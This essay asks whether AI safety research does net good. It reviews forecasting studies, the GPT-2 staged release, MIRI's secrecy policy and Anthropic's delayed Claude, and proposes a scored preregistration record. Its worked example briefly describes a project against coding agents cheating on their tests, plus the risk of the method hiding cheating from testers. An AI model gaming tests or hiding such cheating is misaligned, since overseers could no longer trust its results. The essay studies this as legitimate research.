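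*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models the history of a series of experiments and asked them to predict the score of the next one. Simply guessing the best score so far gave an average error of 0.56 on the paper's scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeated runs of the same experiment vary. The best models had an error of about 0.41, less than halfway from the simple guess to a perfect forecaster.

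| Question | Forecaster | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two ideas scored better? (45 difficult pairs) | Majority of five specialists | 48.9% right | 50% |
| Same question | Best specialist per topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% right | 50% |
| Same question | GPT-4.1, trained for the task | 64.4% right | 50% |
| Will a change raise or lower the score? | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% right | 50% |
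| What will the next experiment score? | Best models | Error of about 0.41 | Error of 0.56 |

Jaffe and Sherburn also had models and 24 human experts direct experiments on assigned problems. To reach the same score, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether models or people can choose a problem worth solving, which is closer to what a safety researcher has to judge.

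### Predicting what follows from a result

A paper's effects are harder to predict than a score because they depend on what other people do with the paper for years afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from citations. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, later compared reviewers' scores with citation counts and found no correlation among accepted papers.

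Grant reviewers did somewhat better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. But when Ferric Fang and two co-authors looked only at grants scored in the top 20%, the scores hardly predicted which ones would be productive. Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones, but not which of several strong proposals will matter most. A capable researcher choosing her next project usually has to choose among several strong options.

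Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *FAME* that leading language models also couldn't reliably predict which new papers would have a high impact. A method that tracked how research topics change over time did better on 3,200 papers. This suggests that much of what determines a paper's impact isn't in its text.

Citations don't reveal whether an impact is good or bad, either. A paper that prevents accidents and one that helps people build dangerous systems could each have 1,000 citations. To predict the sign, a researcher may have to judge whether her method will work, whether companies will adopt it, whether it will still work on later models, and whether developers will respond by taking more risks. If she has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, the chance that she is right about all four is

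0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The researcher's mistakes may cancel out, so she could correctly predict whether her work is net positive or net negative more often than that. But she would be right partly by luck, so her success would be weak evidence that she can judge her next project. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether researchers can predict which safety benchmarks track capabilities, which is easier than predicting a project's net effect.

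### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped a delay would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

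OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But nobody had publicly released a model of the same size, and two other teams had adopted staged release. So OpenAI was right that others could copy the model, and it got some of the extra time it wanted. By November, other groups had released larger models. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

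Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, assessed its predictions five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). He found that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly much later than he expected and with much better systems, and that the damage so far was less than he expected. The most disruptive use, churning out low-quality text to make money, wasn't on OpenAI's list. OpenAI had also imagined an organisation as skilled as itself misusing the model, but misuse spread once simple interfaces let almost anyone use such models.

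OpenAI correctly predicted how people would misuse the model, but was wrong about who would do it, when, and how bad it would be. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know when misuse will happen and how bad it will be, because a short delay does little to prevent harm that is several years away.

The lack of misuse in 2019 could mean that withholding the model worked or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation fits better, since OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse even of the versions it had released. Clark suspects that the delay backfired because it made people want to prove OpenAI wrong by building and releasing similar models. He thinks there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2 without delay. This can't be tested directly, but the people who made the copies could say why they did it. Withholding GPT-2 would have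 kept such models out of other people's hands only temporarily, because by Clark's rough estimate the cost of training one fell from about $50,000 to $250 in five years.

### MIRI's secrecy, 2018–2020

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about alignment, and that he thought it plausible the resulting insights would also help people build more capable AI.

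Soares thought it very hard to know in advance whether an insight would turn out like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and doesn't make ordinary calculations any faster, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research, because its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they could mention an idea without first considering its side effects.

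Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision would at least produce data on the consequences of such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI kept most of its work private and did not reassess that policy. By 2024, it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

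The project did not succeed, even if secrecy helped the researchers think. Open publication might have let an outsider find a flaw sooner, or it might have led the staff to spend months explaining half-formed ideas that nobody used. The closed retreats don't settle which would have happened, because researchers' impressions of how freely they think don't measure progress.

The prediction about capabilities is even harder to score. Soares called the danger plausible without giving a probability or a date, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. The main project was a search for foundations that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and most AI progress since then has come from neural networks. This suggests that publication would have sped up AI very little. But outsiders haven't seen the ideas, so the policy has produced much less data than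 Clark hoped. MIRI could have produced more by writing down a dated prediction about each idea it withheld and releasing the file once publication could no longer do harm.

### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research until March 2023. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, explained that the company had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In an interview covered by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had also waited because it worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive".

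The race began anyway, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This supports the prediction that an impressive chatbot could start one, but it also limits the good that Anthropic's restraint can have done. If Anthropic could have released Claude in July, holding it back delayed the race by about five months at most. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, so Anthropic's restraint didn't remove the pressure to compete.

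Postponing a race by five months also delays advanced AI by much less than five months. Even Habryka thought that powerful AI would have arrived only eight to 16 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. If an early Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, postponing it by five months probably delayed powerful AI by less than that. In exchange, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Because Claude did not come first, nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have done more good as the market leader. Someone who thinks it is more careful than OpenAI could argue that it would have, while someone who thinks competition makes every company reckless could argue the reverse.

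### What distorts the forecast and the verdict

A researcher whose salary depends on a project has a reason to judge it favourably, both before and after doing the work. Other people may not correct her, since they often accept a project as safety research simply because a safety team did it, as Ren and colleagues pointed out. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its belief that progress will be fast. Matuschak, in a set of notes titled *Anthropic*, criticised the company's statement for not discussing the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of which favour acceleration. Critics can also have an interest if they have built a reputation on warning that some line of research is dangerous.

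Financial interest also affects who is left to answer a survey. Suppose 100 people join a research programme, 30 decide that it does harm, and 20 of those 30 quit. In a survey of the 80 who remain, only 12.5% will say it is harmful, even if everyone answers honestly.

AI forecasters may be less prone to one version of this bias. Bansal and colleagues found that models' forecasts for their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas. But the study covered only forecasts of scores in machine-learning tasks. A company's model might still be biased toward the company when asked whether the company's research is good for the world.

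Hindsight makes past forecasts look better or easier than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was and misremember their own predictions. Anthropic may well have feared an arms race in early 2022, but Amodei's account came more than three years after ChatGPT had started one. Tests of AI models' foresight have a similar problem. The *SciImpact* paper (2026), which introduces a test of whether models can predict scientific impact, warns that some questions may be easier because models have already read about prizewinning and highly cited work.

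People also judge foresight from famous cases. Suppose critics warned that 50 projects would greatly speed up AI. Five of them did, and so did five others that nobody had warned about. A history of these ten famous projects would show that critics foresaw half of them. It would leave out the 45 false alarms, so readers wouldn't learn that only one warning in ten was right. *ReviewGuard* (2026) has a mild version of this problem. It compares an AI reviewer with human ones on the 1,000 most-cited of 5,567 accepted papers and counts the AI's higher average rating as a success, but an AI that overrated every paper would also pass that part of the test.

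Disagreements over vague claims are hard to settle. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, people who had spoken with its leaders recalled a policy of not releasing models that pushed the frontier, while others close to the company had never heard of such a policy. There was no published wording to check. By contrast, Habryka's prediction that RLHF would make language models easier to sell and Chan's doubt that H3 would matter in the largest models were specific enough for others to check.

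### A record to write before starting

A researcher can guard against hindsight and vagueness by writing down her predictions before she begins, each with a probability, a date and a way to settle it. She should also record who pays for the work, who else is likely to do it, and which result would make her hold back. Someone outside the project should keep a copy and score the predictions. She should put her estimate of the net effect in a separate part of the record, since nobody will be able to score it.

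Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a researcher with an 18-month grant starts a project to stop coding agents from cheating on their tests. She plans to reward them for admitting that they can't complete a task. She writes down these predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | Date | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method halves the rate of cheating on new tasks | 60% | 31 Dec 2027 | A test she specifies now |
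| It raises the score on ordinary coding tasks by more than two points | 30% | 31 Dec 2027 | The same model, before and after |
| Another group publishes the same idea first | 25% | 30 Jun 2028 | The outside scorer compares the papers |
| A leading company reports using it | 15% | 31 Dec 2029 | The company's public documents |
| A paper mainly about capabilities builds on it | 40% | 31 Dec 2029 | The outside scorer reads the papers that cite it |
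| Somebody uses it to hide cheating from testers | 5% | 31 Dec 2029 | Public incident reports |

She adds that without her, a company would probably have developed the method nine months later, so she counts only nine months of both the benefit and the acceleration. If the coding score rises by more than two points and cheating falls by less than a quarter, she will consult two outside researchers before publishing. In the separate part, she guesses that the work will lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points and bring advanced AI half a day closer. If losing a year adds one percentage point of risk, losing half a day adds about 0.0014 points, for a net reduction of 0.0006 points.

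To score a prediction, the outside scorer takes the difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. Suppose that the method halves cheating, raises the coding score by three points and leads to a capabilities paper, and that the other three events don't happen. Her average score is

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.00) / 6 ≈ 0.18

She did fairly well overall, since answering 50% to everything would score 0.25 and lower is better. But she gave each of the two capabilities externalities less than a 50% chance, and both happened. Six predictions are too few to show whether she tends to underestimate these effects. If she underestimates them again in her next three projects, she should raise her estimates of acceleration, which would probably erase a net gain as small as 0.0006 points.

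A researcher could improve her score by predicting only easy things, so the outside scorer should choose some of the questions. If some of her ideas are too sensitive to make public, she can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which reveals nothing about its contents but lets others confirm later that she hasn't changed it.

Her guess about the nine months is still untested, but funders could help test it. Some already use lotteries to choose between applications of about equal quality. If a funder tracked the losing applications as well as the winning ones, it could see how often someone else did the unfunded work, how much later, and whether a company adopted it.
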